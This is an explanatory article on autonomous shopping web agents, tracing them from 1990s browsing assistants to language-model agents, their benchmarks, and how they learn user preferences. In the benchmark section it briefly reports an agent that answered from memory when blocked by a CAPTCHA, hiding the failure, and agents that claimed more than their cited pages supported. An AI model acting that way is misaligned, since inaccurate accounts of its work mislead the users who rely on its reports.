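# Search bots and autonomous web agents that learn user preferences: how they work and where they go wrong

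## What is a web agent that acts for a user?

A web agent is a program that reads web pages and takes actions on them to serve a particular user's goal. It mostly does what a person does in a browser, such as following links, typing into search boxes, putting items in a basket and paying. Many web agents also keep a preference profile, a stored description of what the user likes, so the user doesn't have to explain everything again each time. Researchers were building early related programs by the 1990s, and large companies have offered web agents to the public since 2025, mainly for shopping. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, names Amazon, Google, Walmart, Disney, Uber and OpenAI among Meta's rivals in this market.

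Suppose a user asks such an agent for a 55-inch television under $600, but doesn't say that the living room gets direct sun all afternoon, that three devices must plug into the set, or that they would never buy a refurbished one. This is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out details the agent needs to choose correctly. How much the missing details matter depends on the job. Sataua remarks that asking AI to find the cheapest television differs from letting it pick one. The agent can get prices from the shop's page, but it can't learn there that the user's living room is sunny in the afternoon.

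### Crawlers, search engines and recommender systems

What separates a web agent from similar programs is whose goal it serves and whether it does anything beyond supplying information.

A crawler automatically follows links and collects pages, usually for an index rather than for one person's task. Pattie Maes, who directed the Autonomous Agents group at the MIT Media Lab, made this distinction in 1995. According to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, she called a program that knows one person's habits and acts for that person a "user bot", and gave an electronic shopper as an example. She called a program that does a general job for everyone on a network, such as indexing the Web, a "task bot".

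A search engine serves the user only while it answers a query. It looks up the words in an index that crawlers have built and returns a list of links. The user then opens the links, compares the options and makes any purchase.

Recommender systems are more personal. They predict which items a given person will like, often by finding other people with similar tastes. Maes's group put two of them on the Web, HOMR for music and Webhound for web pages. The user filled in a survey, and the program compared the answers with other users' profiles to find that person's "nearest neighbors". It then recommended items, and any further action was up to the user. Many recommender systems today also belong to a shop or a streaming service, which has its own reasons for favouring one item over another.

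In practice, the boundaries are blurred. A web agent may use a search engine many times in one task. MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) describes an assistant that can help fill a cart, track prices and buy essential products, all on the site of the company that profits from the sale. The assistant clearly acts, but it is harder to tell from its features whose goal it serves when the shopper's interests conflict with Amazon's.

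### How much the agent does on its own

An agent's authority is the set of actions the user has permitted it to take. There are roughly three levels. An agent that *suggests* would answer the television request with a few models and their links. An agent that *acts after approval* would put one television in the basket, fill in the delivery address and stop at an approval step, where it must wait until the user permits the next action. An agent that *acts alone* would pay without asking, and the user would learn of the purchase from the receipt.

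These levels apply better to single actions than to whole products. The same agent may search and compare alone but need approval to spend money. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and total, selects a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the agent then pays with a token that stands in for the card details. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

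It is less clear whether users want that. In a *Vogue Business* survey that Sataua cites, only 31% of respondents said they would hand their shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history, and 72% said they would not share card details. A fashion publication's survey may overstate the reluctance, since some people enjoy shopping for clothes but few enjoy routine purchases such as printer ink.

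*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) gave a precise version of the three levels. Maes and Kozierok built one assistant for e-mail and another for scheduling meetings. Each compared the current situation with stored situations, predicted what the user would do, and computed its confidence in the prediction. Confidence was high when the closest stored situations agreed with one another and were similar to the current one. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggested the predicted action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking, and the user could call up a report of everything it had done this way. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence before the assistant did something hard to reverse.

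The design is attractive, but it has a major weakness in shopping. Maes and Kozierok stated explicitly that their assistants could learn only from repetitive behaviour. People file e-mail every day but buy a television only every few years, so the agent has almost no earlier cases to compare with when a mistake would cost the most.

The word "autonomous" causes some confusion because it has a second meaning, which concerns when a program runs rather than what it is permitted to do. *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997), a paper on software that helps people browse, defines an interface agent as a program that can change what the user sees and works with on the screen without being explicitly told to. It defines an autonomous agent as one that runs in parallel with the user, and may stay active long after the user has moved on or switched off the computer. A program can be either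 one without being the other. A help system that watches the user and offers advice is an interface agent but does nothing in the background, while a service that sends an email whenever a chosen web page changes is autonomous but doesn't change what is on the user's screen.

Lieberman's own program, Letizia, was both autonomous and an interface agent, but it only made suggestions. An agent's autonomy in Lieberman's sense is independent of how much it can do without approval. An agent that searches for televisions overnight but waits for the user's approval before buying one is still autonomous in this sense. Lieberman also required that the user be able to watch an autonomous interface agent at work, but many current products drop this condition or make it optional in practice. Meta's Muse, for instance, has its own browser on a dedicated virtual machine, according to Meta's *Introducing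 Muse* (2026). It keeps working after users close the app, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026), so it can work without anyone watching.

Lieberman advised designers that an agent should "suggest rather than act". On this view, autonomous interface agents work best where no single decision is critical, as when choosing the next web page to read. Letizia could make quick, rough guesses because a user could dismiss a poor suggestion at a glance, and the agent would have another chance in a minute. An agent that buys a television has only one chance, and a mistake can be undone only if the shop's returns policy allows it.

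### From knowbots to shopping agents

The idea is older than the Web. In *The Digital Library Project*, Kahn and Cerf (1988) proposed a national digital library in which programs named Knowbots would fetch documents. A Knowbot could copy itself, exchange messages with other Knowbots and move between computers. In one example, a user wants a document but can describe it only in general terms. An interface Knowbot interprets the request and checks that it is valid. A search Knowbot then draws up a plan, perhaps with help from a Knowbot that specialises in the subject, and creates temporary retrieval Knowbots. If the document is not in the user's own collection, a retrieval Knowbot searches the network for it.

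Kahn and Cerf also foresaw that a request might match too many items. In their example, a user asks for a message about workstation design that arrived six to eight months earlier. A few hundred messages might fit, and the system might then have to offer the user choices. They left how best to do this as a research question. They could at least assume that the user had one particular document in mind and would recognise it on sight, whereas the television buyer may have no particular set in mind.

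The 1988 report was mostly a plan, and it left largely open how to build Knowbots. Some of the plan was carried out. *KNOWBOTS(TM) Deliver The Goods*, a 1991 article, describes a nearly complete system for searching several databases of the US National Library of Medicine in parallel.

Maes's "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (Communications of the ACM, 1994) made agents a popular subject. Maes wrote that ordinary software makes the user start every task and monitor every event. *Agents*, Brandeis University's course notes on the article, quotes the conclusion that this would have to change if untrained people were to use computers and networks effectively. Maes proposed a personal assistant that becomes more useful as it learns the user's interests and habits. The article posed the problems of competence (how the program gets the knowledge to decide when and how to help)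 and trust (how the user comes to feel comfortable handing a task over). Maes's example agents sorted e-mail, scheduled meetings, filtered news and picked books or music.

Maes expected the competence problem to persist. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, Maes said that agents would always make mistakes, and that anyone who delegates a task, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy. That description is fair, but it leaves open how much accuracy is lost and who notices.

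Several browsing assistants appeared in the same years. While the user read a page, Letizia fetched the pages one link away, then those two links away. It judged them by keywords from pages the user had already visited and showed the promising ones in a separate window. Lieberman gives the example of someone who has been reading about France and about jazz and then opens a Boston events calendar. Letizia could bring up a French jazz festival a couple of links further on. The similar WebWatcher marked recommended links with a pair of eyeballs, and Syskill & Webert learned from users' ratings of pages. Shopping bots collected prices from online stores. They did best with standardised goods such as books and CDs, where one copy is as good as another and price is nearly all that matters, which is not true of televisions.

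All these programs were narrow. According to MIT News, Maes acknowledged in 1995 that the agents useful at the time each had only one area of expertise. The 1993 e-mail assistant, for example, was narrow because its programmers had specified by hand what it could take into account: the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had replied. To make it shop for televisions, somebody would have had to write a new list and probably rules for reading each shop's pages.

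The consumer agents of 2025 and 2026 are much broader, though their makers are still working out how much to let them do. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a purchasing feature, Instant Checkout, in the fall of 2025 and quickly moved away from it. By March 2026 the company had a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, and in November it returned to purchases with the Wallet, which includes an approval step.

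### What language models changed

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well, and then train it further to follow instructions. Many current models also accept images, including pictures of web pages.

For web agents, this removed two obstacles. Older shopping bots needed a rule for where each store displayed its prices, and a page redesign could break the rule. A language model can usually find the price without such a rule, because it has learned from many kinds of text what prices look like and what tends to appear near them. It can also turn an ordinary request, such as "something for the living room, not too expensive", into a search, which a program that expected a product code could not do.

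On its own, a language model only produces output such as text. Another program makes it an agent by running it in a loop. The program gives the model the user's request, any relevant part of the preference profile, a record of the steps so far and some version of the current page (*observe*). The model writes the next action, such as a click on the filter for 55-inch screens (*decide*), and the program carries it out in a browser (*act*). The loop then repeats with the updated page. It ends when the model reports that the task is complete, or when the agent reaches an approval step or a limit on time or number of steps. Kahn and Cerf had imagined separate Knowbots for interpreting the request, planning the search and fetching the result. In this design, a single model can interpret the request, plan the search and revise the plan after every page.

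In one possible run, the agent opens a shop's site, searches for televisions, and limits the results to 55-inch sets costing at most $600. It opens four product pages, reads the specifications and review scores, and puts the best-reviewed set in the basket. It clicks correctly throughout, but the set is refurbished, has only two sockets for the user's three devices, and has a glossy screen that will reflect the window.

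Nothing in the request ruled out the refurbished television, so operating the website more accurately would not have helped. A language model can reasonably guess what television buyers want in general, and the guess is often good enough. But the agent could learn what this buyer wanted only from the preference profile or through elicitation, which means asking the user questions to obtain missing preferences. If the agent lacks that information, the user's last protection is the approval step, which works only if they notice the word "refurbished" next to the total.

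## How does an agent find and read web pages?

An agent comparing televisions needs the web pages that describe them. Either a crawler has already collected those pages, or the agent opens them itself during the task. Many agents combine the two methods by starting with a search engine, which relies on a crawler, and then opening some of the results.

### Crawling and browsing

A crawler starts with a list of known addresses and keeps a queue of pages to visit, called the frontier. It takes an address from the queue, fetches the page, and extracts the text and links. It adds the text to an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, and adds any links it hasn't seen before to the queue. Googlebot, the crawler behind Google Search, broadly works this way, so it can't find a new page until a page it knows links there or the site's owner submits the address.

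Ranking usually comes later, when somebody searches. One simple measure of relevance is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". A word's score for a page is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. "Television" scores high on a page about televisions, while "the" scores about zero on any page because nearly every page contains it, so *N*/*n* is close to 1 and its log is close to 0.

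A browsing agent also follows links, but only those that seem necessary for the task. This is slow because the user must wait for each page to load. But the agent gets the current version of each page, and it can reach pages that exist only after somebody fills in a form, such as a delivery quote for one address.

Saved copies of web pages go out of date quite quickly. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly graded an agent's answers to 77 everyday tasks against the current versions of the pages the agent had cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, though the answers hadn't changed. An agent that relied on month-old copies of shop pages would presumably get some prices wrong.

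### Looking a few links ahead

Letizia, the 1990s browsing assistant, combined the two methods by crawling a small area around the page the user was reading. Lieberman noticed that browsers encourage people to search depth-first, clicking through one link after another. They can follow a fruitless path a long way and miss a better page just one link off it. Letizia's breadth-first search, which covered the nearest pages first, could find that page.

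The number of pages in a breadth-first search grows quickly with each step. If every page has 30 links, there are 30 pages one link away, 900 two links away and 27,000 three links away. Letizia kept the search manageable by restarting from the new page whenever the user moved, typically after two or three minutes. It could also save the old search in case the user soon came back. It scored pages by TF-IDF, which Lieberman admitted was not very reliable but was quick to compute.

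MIT Media Lab's *An Advisory Agent for Web Browsing* describes the aim as staying "just a few steps ahead of the user". This requires a user who is browsing, because Letizia used each click to decide which of the 30 branches to explore and searched while the user read. An agent that shops alone gets no clicks, so it must choose the branches itself.

### Learning the layout of a shop

Once an agent has found a shop's page, it must work out which part describes the product. HTML, the code in which people write web pages, specifies how to display a number but usually doesn't identify it as a price. Some early shopping bots, such as BargainFinder, relied on hand-written rules for this. *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes ShopBot, a program that could work out the rules from little more than the address of a shop's home page.

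ShopBot relied on shops wanting to be easy for people to use. Most had a search box, each described all its products in the same format, and each started a new product on a new line. ShopBot studied a shop as follows:

1. It followed links from the home page to find forms, and discarded any that asked for things like a phone number.
2. It searched for products that don't exist, such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", to learn what the shop's "not found" page looked like.
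3. It searched for several popular products and stripped off the top and bottom sections that the results pages had in common.
4. It reduced each remaining line to its layout, for example "list item, text, link, text". It scored each layout by how many of its lines contained text, a price or other required details, and took the winner as the shop's product format.

If a shop had several search forms, ShopBot kept the one whose results scored best. All this took 5 to 15 minutes per shop, and ShopBot had to repeat it only if the shop changed its layout. When a user asked for a product, ShopBot searched all the shops at once, picked out the lines that matched each shop's format and sorted them by price.

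ShopBot worked at all ten software shops that an independent person found, although it needed help reaching the search form at one. Doorenbos and colleagues also asked seven novices to find the best prices for four programs. The three who used ShopBot took 13 minutes on average, compared with 58 for the two who had only the browser's search tools and 112 for the two who also had a list of shop addresses. The list may have slowed people down because checking every shop was tedious. Seven people are too few to measure the time saved, but it was probably large.

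ShopBot couldn't tell an upgrade from the full product, and because upgrades are cheaper, they went to the top of its list. The refurbished television poses the same problem, since any agent that sorts by price will tend to put the inferior version first. ShopBot's technology soon reached the public in a product called Jango, which could also initiate an order, according to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997).

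Some recent agents also study a site before they use it. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes an agent that clicks through each site once before any task, adds newly found pages to a list of pages to visit and saves a map. In long lists, it explores only one item and assumes the others work the same way. Without the saved map, its success rate on 165 test tasks fell from 58.8% to 51.2%. However, those tasks used simulated sites, and a map of a real shop's site would go out of date when the shop changed its pages.

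### Requests and labels

Not every shop wants such visitors. When Doorenbos and colleagues informally tried BargainFinder, three of the eight shops it visited blocked it.

Websites conventionally use a text file called robots.txt to ask programs to stay out. The file names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. A site can identify a visiting program by the User-Agent header, a line in each request that names the software. Googlebot's header, for instance, contains the word "Googlebot".

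Robots.txt is a request, and a server can send a page to a program that has never read it. The people who run the program decide whether it obeys. The sender also writes the User-Agent header and can put anything there. Most ordinary browsers, for example, still begin theirs with "Mozilla", because some sites in the 1990s sent their more advanced pages only to browsers with that name. An agent that operates an ordinary copy of Chrome will usually send Chrome's User-Agent header, so the header may not distinguish the agent from a person.

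A site that wants to keep programs out needs an actual barrier, such as a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). Whether it has a legal right to exclude them is a separate question. It is also unclear whether a file written for crawlers should apply to an agent that opens six pages at one person's request. Klepper and Kulikowski (2025), in *Introduction to agents*, a Google guide for web developers, call agents the latest kind of web user, but also write that they "crawl pages on behalf of the user".

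### What the model receives and what it can do

Once the agent has a page, it can give the language model the page's code, its accessibility tree, a screenshot, or some combination.

The page code usually comes from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The code is exact, and it can include text far below the visible part of the page, the address behind each link and the options in a closed menu. But it is very long, and much of it concerns layout.

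The accessibility tree is a simplified version of a web page that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. It lists each element's role, name and state, so a button for buying a television appears as something like "button: Add to basket". This is close to what an agent needs, but only if the site's developers have labelled the elements properly. An unlabelled basket icon may appear only as "button".

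Even this shorter format can be too long for a small model to handle well. The WebChallenger agent normally shows its model one-sentence summaries of the sections of a page, and the model chooses which sections to read in full. When Hwang and colleagues gave it the whole accessibility tree instead, the average prompt grew from 1,850 to 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the success rate fell from 58.8% to 41.2%. The drop might have been smaller with a larger model.

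A screenshot preserves the page's appearance, such as the glossy screen in the television's product photo. But it leaves out anything beyond the visible area and any values that appear only when the pointer rests on a chart. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) found that screenshots also missed some drop-down menus, because the browser draws them outside the page. It also found that some sites use custom fonts to hide numbers from programs, so the code contains meaningless characters and only the screenshot shows the digits.

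Han's agent can click, drag, scroll, hover, fill in a box, choose from a menu, press keys, search for text on the page, go back, reload and submit a final answer. It works from screenshots, so it gives the coordinates of each click. An agent that reads page code can name the element to click instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a model that can click by coordinates or write code that operates the browser.

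Even when the model chooses the right action, the agent can fail to carry it out on the page. Han's agent at first missed nearly everything it tried to click. The service running the model was shrinking each screenshot from 1920 × 1080 pixels to about 1440 × 810, and the model gave coordinates for the smaller image, so every click landed three-quarters of the way from the top left corner to its target. A version that fixed this and some other faults completed 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8. Over four entries to a competition on live websites, Han raised the agent's score from 31 to 57 out of 100 without changing the model, Claude Opus 4.6. A benchmark score therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

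### Why long tasks fail

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, an agent completes all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 95%, that falls to about 36%. To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, it would need about 99.5% reliability at every step.

Real tasks can be much longer. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks on live websites, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, took 81 steps on average and fully completed 44.5% of the tasks. By the formula, 99% reliability per step gives a 44% chance of completing 81 steps.

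The match is partly luck, since the formula's assumptions are wrong. Agents recover from many mistakes, such as by going back a page, so their reliability at each step may well be below 99%. Errors also aren't independent. Han's model sometimes added stray formatting markers to the text it typed into search boxes. The agent's record of earlier steps then included the markers, which led the model to repeat them. Of the 13 affected runs that Han could score, 12 failed.

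The results of Jang and colleagues also show errors clustering in certain tasks. Each task had about six checkpoints, and Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of them. If it had missed checkpoints independently, it would have met all six in only about 10% of tasks, but it did so in 44.5%. The clustering is probably due in part to some tasks being harder than others. A chart on the *Odysseys* website shows that success rises with the number of steps allowed but levels off after about 80.

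### Results on live websites

Agents got much better at short tasks in about a year. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and counts a task as hard if it takes 11 steps or more. GPT-5 scored highest among the 2025 models that Princeton University lists, at 42.33%. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, using screenshots alone. By August 2026, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* ranked an agent from a company called Hark first, at 97.7%, as graded by people. Hwang and colleagues reached 51.0% in June 2026 with two small models that anyone can download.

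These scores aren't strictly comparable. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* notes that OpenAI used a different AI judge from some competitors. Judges also make mistakes. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that WebJudge, an AI judge designed for this benchmark, agrees with people 85% to 87% of the time on average, depending on the model used. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade the same recorded runs of two older models under two rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 8.33 points when the judge had to decide whether each task had probably succeeded, but by only 1.33 when the record had to support success. A lead of a few points on such a benchmark therefore means little, but a rise from 42% to 97% is much too large for the judging to explain.

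Agents score lower on harder tests. *ClawBench* (2026) has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, some of which require the agent to submit information as well as read it. Steel.dev lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the leader, at 33.3%. One part of WebRetriever requires an agent to operate a live site and bring back an exact answer. The best published baseline that Han lists for that part is 47%, for Claude Opus 4.8.

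In the most recent of these results, from November 2026, Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of agent and model on the 77 EverydayBench tasks. To pass, an answer had to score at least 85% overall with no seriously deficient part. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, passing 42 tasks each (54.55%). GPT-6 Sol's pass rate ranged from 29.87% at low effort to 45.45% at maximum effort. Even the best agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. The agents ran from command-line tools, so the benchmark tested their finished work more than their ability to click through web pages.

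Some failures on live sites happen because the site blocks the agent, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these are mixed in with failures caused by the agent's own limits. How the agent reacts to a barrier still matters. When an early version of Han's agent met a CAPTCHA, it answered from memory instead, and a user who saw only the answer might never have noticed.

The instructions in these benchmarks also contain much more information than most shoppers would give an agent. Those in *Odysseys* average 272 words and include details such as price ranges and which sites to use.

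## How does an agent learn what a person wants?

Few people would list all their preferences when asking an agent to buy a television, so the agent must infer the rest from other evidence. It can use two kinds. Explicit feedback is what a user says about their preferences, such as ratings, instructions and answers to questions. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which an agent infers preferences, such as clicks, reading time and purchases.

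### What ratings and clicks can show

Explicit feedback is usually easier to interpret. An agent can apply a rule like "Never buy refurbished" to any product. A rating is vaguer. If the user gives a television's page a thumbs up, the agent learns that they liked something about it, but not whether it was the price or the matte screen.

The main problem with explicit feedback is that people give little of it. Lieberman thought that even an interaction of a couple of seconds could interrupt users enough to stop them giving it. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, add that people are generally unwilling to describe their own tastes, and that these descriptions soon go out of date.

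Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the user, and Lieberman described it as information the user gives "for free". Somebody who compares televisions for an hour may click a hundred times without rating anything. But each click is weak evidence. A user might spend ten minutes on a page because it is interesting, because it is confusing or because the phone rang. Products the user didn't click are even harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked them or never scrolled down to them.

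Neither kind of feedback helps much with a preference the user has never had reason to express. Someone who has never owned a glossy screen probably hasn't told anyone that they hate reflections, and nothing in their browsing would show it.

### Profiles made of words

Most browsing assistants of the 1990s represented a person's interests as a list of weighted words. The weights were often TF-IDF scores, which multiply a word's count on the page by the log of its rarity. Letizia used this measure to score pages.

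Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages, of which 10 contain "OLED" (a type of screen) and 500 contain "television". One page contains "OLED" 5 times and "television" 12 times. With logs to base 2, "OLED" gets a weight of 5 × log₂(1,000/10), or about 33, and "television" gets 12 × log₂(1,000/500), which is 12. "OLED" has the higher weight because fewer pages in the collection contain it, even though it occurs less often on this page.

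Letizia recorded the address of every page the user chose, read the pages and built a profile from their keywords. It could save the profile at the end of a session and reload it in the next. The user never had to rate a page, because Letizia treated choosing a link as a sign of interest. *Exploring the Web with Reconnaissance Agents*, a later article on Letizia, describes an experiment that displayed the program's estimate of the user's interest as they browsed. The estimate rose steadily while the user explored one subject and dropped abruptly when they changed to another.

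A profile made of a single list of words can mix up a person's interests. This sometimes helps, as when Letizia combined French culture and jazz to find a French jazz festival. But the same article gives the example of someone who likes computer music and New Orleans architecture, and doesn't care about computer architecture or New Orleans music. A single list would match all four subjects equally well. PowerScout, a related program, let the user keep a separate profile for each interest and add a page to the current one by clicking a button. Letizia was simpler to use, but it didn't show users their profiles, so they had no direct way to correct a mistake.

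### Learning from the links people follow

*WebWatcher* (Armstrong, Freitag and colleagues, 1995) describes an agent that learned from links as well as pages. The user first filled in a form about what they wanted, such as a paper by a certain author. WebWatcher then rewrote every link on each page to pass through its own server, so it could record which links the user followed. The user ended the search by clicking either "I found it" or "I give up".

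Each time a user clicked a link, WebWatcher treated that link as a positive example and every other link on the page as a negative one. It described each link by about 530 yes-or-no features. These recorded whether particular words appeared in the link, in the sentence around it or in the headings above it, and whether words from the user's stated goal appeared in any of those places.

Armstrong and colleagues compared several ways of learning from these examples. One used TF-IDF weights. It treated each link as a vector, meaning a list of numbers with one for each feature, and added up the vectors of all the links that people had followed. It did the same for the links they had passed over. To score a new link **x**, it compared it with the two totals, **f** (followed) and **p** (passed over):

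score = cos(**x**, **f**) − cos(**x**, **p**).

The cosine of two such vectors is 1 if they contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. A link therefore scored well if it resembled the ones people had followed more than the ones they had ignored.

The most accurate first suggestions came from another method, Winnow, which gives each feature a weight and learns by multiplying the weights up or down. In the test, three people made a total of 30 searches for technical papers. In 30% of cases, Winnow's first choice was the link the user followed, and in 54% that link was among its top three. A random choice would have been right 6% of the time, since pages had 16 links on average.

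This was a good result for so little data, but WebWatcher's designers ultimately wanted to estimate the probability that a link was on the shortest path to a particular user's goal. Their records didn't contain that information, so they estimated the probability that an arbitrary user would click the link. Seven of the 30 searches failed, but the clicks in those searches still counted as positive examples, so a link that everyone clicked would have scored well even if it helped no one reach their goal.

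WebWatcher also learned more about people in general than about any one person. A later version gave over 5,000 tours of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages. It based its advice partly on how earlier visitors had moved around the site (Joachims, Freitag and Mitchell, *WebWatcher*, 1997). Those visitors' paths are useful for advising a new user with no history, but they can't reveal facts about that particular user, such as having a sunny living room.

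### Ratings and naive Bayes

*Syskill & Webert* (Pazzani, Muramatsu and Billsus, 1996) relied on explicit feedback. It added buttons to each web page so that the user could rate the page hot, lukewarm or cold, and then learned to separate hot pages from the rest. It recorded only whether a word appeared on a page, not how often.

By default the program used a naive Bayes classifier. *Learning Probabilistic User Profiles* (Ackerman, Billsus and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting profile as containing the prior probability that a page was hot, regardless of its words. For each chosen word, the profile also held the probability that a hot page contained it and the probability that a cold page did. The program estimated all of these from the pages the user had rated.

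Take a user who is reading about televisions, and suppose that 30% of pages interest them. The word "OLED" appears on 40% of the interesting pages and 5% of the others. "Sponsored" appears on 10% of the interesting pages and 30% of the others. A new page contains "OLED" but not "sponsored". To find the probability that it is interesting, multiply the prior by the probability of each observation, once for interesting pages and once for the others:

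- Interesting: 0.3 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.108
- Other: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0245

The probability that the page is interesting is the first number divided by the sum of both, 0.108 / 0.1325, or about 0.82. Syskill & Webert recommended pages above 0.5 by default, so it would recommend this one. If the page contained both words, the probability would be about 0.53, just above the threshold. If it contained only "sponsored", the probability would be about 0.08.

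The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within the interesting pages and within the uninteresting ones. This is often false. Suppose the word "contrast" appears on exactly the same pages as "OLED". It adds no information, but the classifier would count the same evidence twice, raising the probability from 0.82 to 0.97. Naive Bayes can therefore be much too confident even when it ranks pages sensibly.

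The program also had to choose which words to use, since a collection of pages contains thousands. It picked those with the highest information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the rating. For a set of pages *S* and a word *W*, this is

gain = *I*(*S*) − [P(*W* present) × *I*(*S* with *W*) + P(*W* absent) × *I*(*S* without *W*)].

Here *I* is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of pages with each rating. It is highest when half the pages are hot and zero when they all have the same rating. In the television example, "OLED" has a gain of about 0.13 and "sponsored" about 0.04, so the program would choose "OLED" first. Pazzani and colleagues kept the 128 words with the highest gain.

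They tested the program on six sets of pages rated by four people. After learning from 20 rated pages, naive Bayes predicted the user's other ratings correctly 77.1% of the time on average. On a set of pages about films, Ackerman and colleagues found that the program's accuracy rose from little better than chance after 10 ratings to over 80% after 35. Rating 35 pages may be reasonable for someone who follows a research topic for years, but it is a lot of work for someone who just wants to buy a television.

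Some errors occurred because the program had only the text of web pages to work with. One user rated musicians after listening to their songs, which the program could not analyze. In other cases it recommended a dull page because text at the bottom described interesting sites elsewhere.

It also failed when it had to learn several interests at once. Ackerman and colleagues pooled more than 450 pages on five topics, all rated by one person, who marked 69.5% of them cold. The classifier did hardly better than guessing "cold" every time. A word that separates good pages from bad in music may not help in medicine, and the program had too few examples to learn which words mattered for each topic. More complex learning methods did no better. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that users should name a topic and let the program learn a separate profile for each one.

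### Scrolling and mouse movements

Goecks and Shavlik (1999), in *Automatically Labeling Web Pages Based on Normal User Actions*, tried to learn how users would rate pages without asking them. Their program recorded the share of links a user clicked on each page and the amount of scrolling and mouse activity, on the theory that people do more on pages that interest them. If the user came back to a page within 20 minutes, the program added the new actions to the old ones, because people often return to a useful starting page several times.

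The program then trained a neural network, a set of adjustable weights, to predict these three numbers from the words on a page. It looked for 107 words and phrases that the researchers had supplied. A word in the title counted for more than one in the body, and each repetition of a word counted for less than the one before. Once trained, such a network could estimate how active the user would be on a page they had never seen, and an agent could collect promising pages overnight.

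Goecks collected the data by visiting 200 pages while acting as someone interested in machine learning. On average, the user clicked about 20% of the links on a page, and the network's typical error was 7 percentage points. Scrolling and mouse activity were measured as counts of events divided by 100. Scrolling averaged 0.40, with a typical error of 0.05, and mouse activity averaged 0.70, with a typical error of 0.13. A network can also get errors this small if a person behaves much the same way on every page.

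The more serious problem is that nobody in the experiment said which pages were interesting. Goecks and Shavlik expected the three measures to correlate with real interest but said they hadn't tested this. They had shown only that a program could predict scrolling. They also noted that bookmarking a page was probably the best sign of interest but too rare to be much use. Online shopping has a similar problem, since a purchase is stronger evidence of interest than a click but purchases are much rarer.

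### Memories written by a language model

All these programs had to turn a person's interests into numbers attached to particular words. A language model can instead read a record of what someone did and write a note such as "usually chooses mystery films rated above 6". The agent stores the note and adds it to the model's prompt when it is relevant. The model needs no retraining, because only the prompt differs between users. A user could also read and correct the note, if the product allowed it.

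A browsing history is hard to learn from because it is long and mostly irrelevant. Yang and colleagues tested whether a program could find a user's preference by picking their most frequent click. For tasks on one website, this was right only 6.9% of the time, because the most common clicks were on things like search buttons, menus and cookie banners. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant visits, it was right only 41.4% of the time. A language model that read the whole history without this help was right 61.9% of the time.

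Yang and colleagues designed a memory system called PACMEM to make histories easier to use. It starts with a log that gives the time, page address, page element and action for each step, and builds two kinds of memory from it:

1. **Cut the history into segments.** A language model reads the log and starts a new segment wherever the user seems to have moved on to a different activity.
2. **Join segments into episodes.** PACMEM computes an embedding for each segment, which is a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If two neighbouring segments have a cosine similarity above 0.75, PACMEM joins them. A language model decides the other cases.
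3. **Write factual memories.** A language model turns each episode into a record with a title, times, page addresses and the actions the user took.
4. **Write preference memories.** PACMEM links any two factual memories whose similarity is above 0.5. Memories that are connected, directly or through others, form a cluster. A language model reads each cluster and describes the pattern, such as a favourite site or a usual way of choosing.

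Suppose a user compares televisions at two shops in May and looks at soundbars in June, each time ticking a box to hide refurbished products. They also order printer ink. PACMEM might store the television visits as one episode and the soundbar visit as another, then cluster the two episodes and record that the user avoids refurbished electronics. The ink order would probably go in a different cluster.

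When the user makes a request, PACMEM computes the request's embedding and finds the six closest memories of each kind. If the request mentions a time, such as "last Tuesday", PACMEM adds factual memories from that time. A language model then scores each candidate from 0 to 10 for how useful it is to the task. PACMEM discards those below 5 and gives the agent at most three factual and four preference memories. The scoring matters because a memory on a similar topic isn't always useful. For example, a request for a television may closely match an old visit to a television repair site, which is little help in choosing a set to buy.

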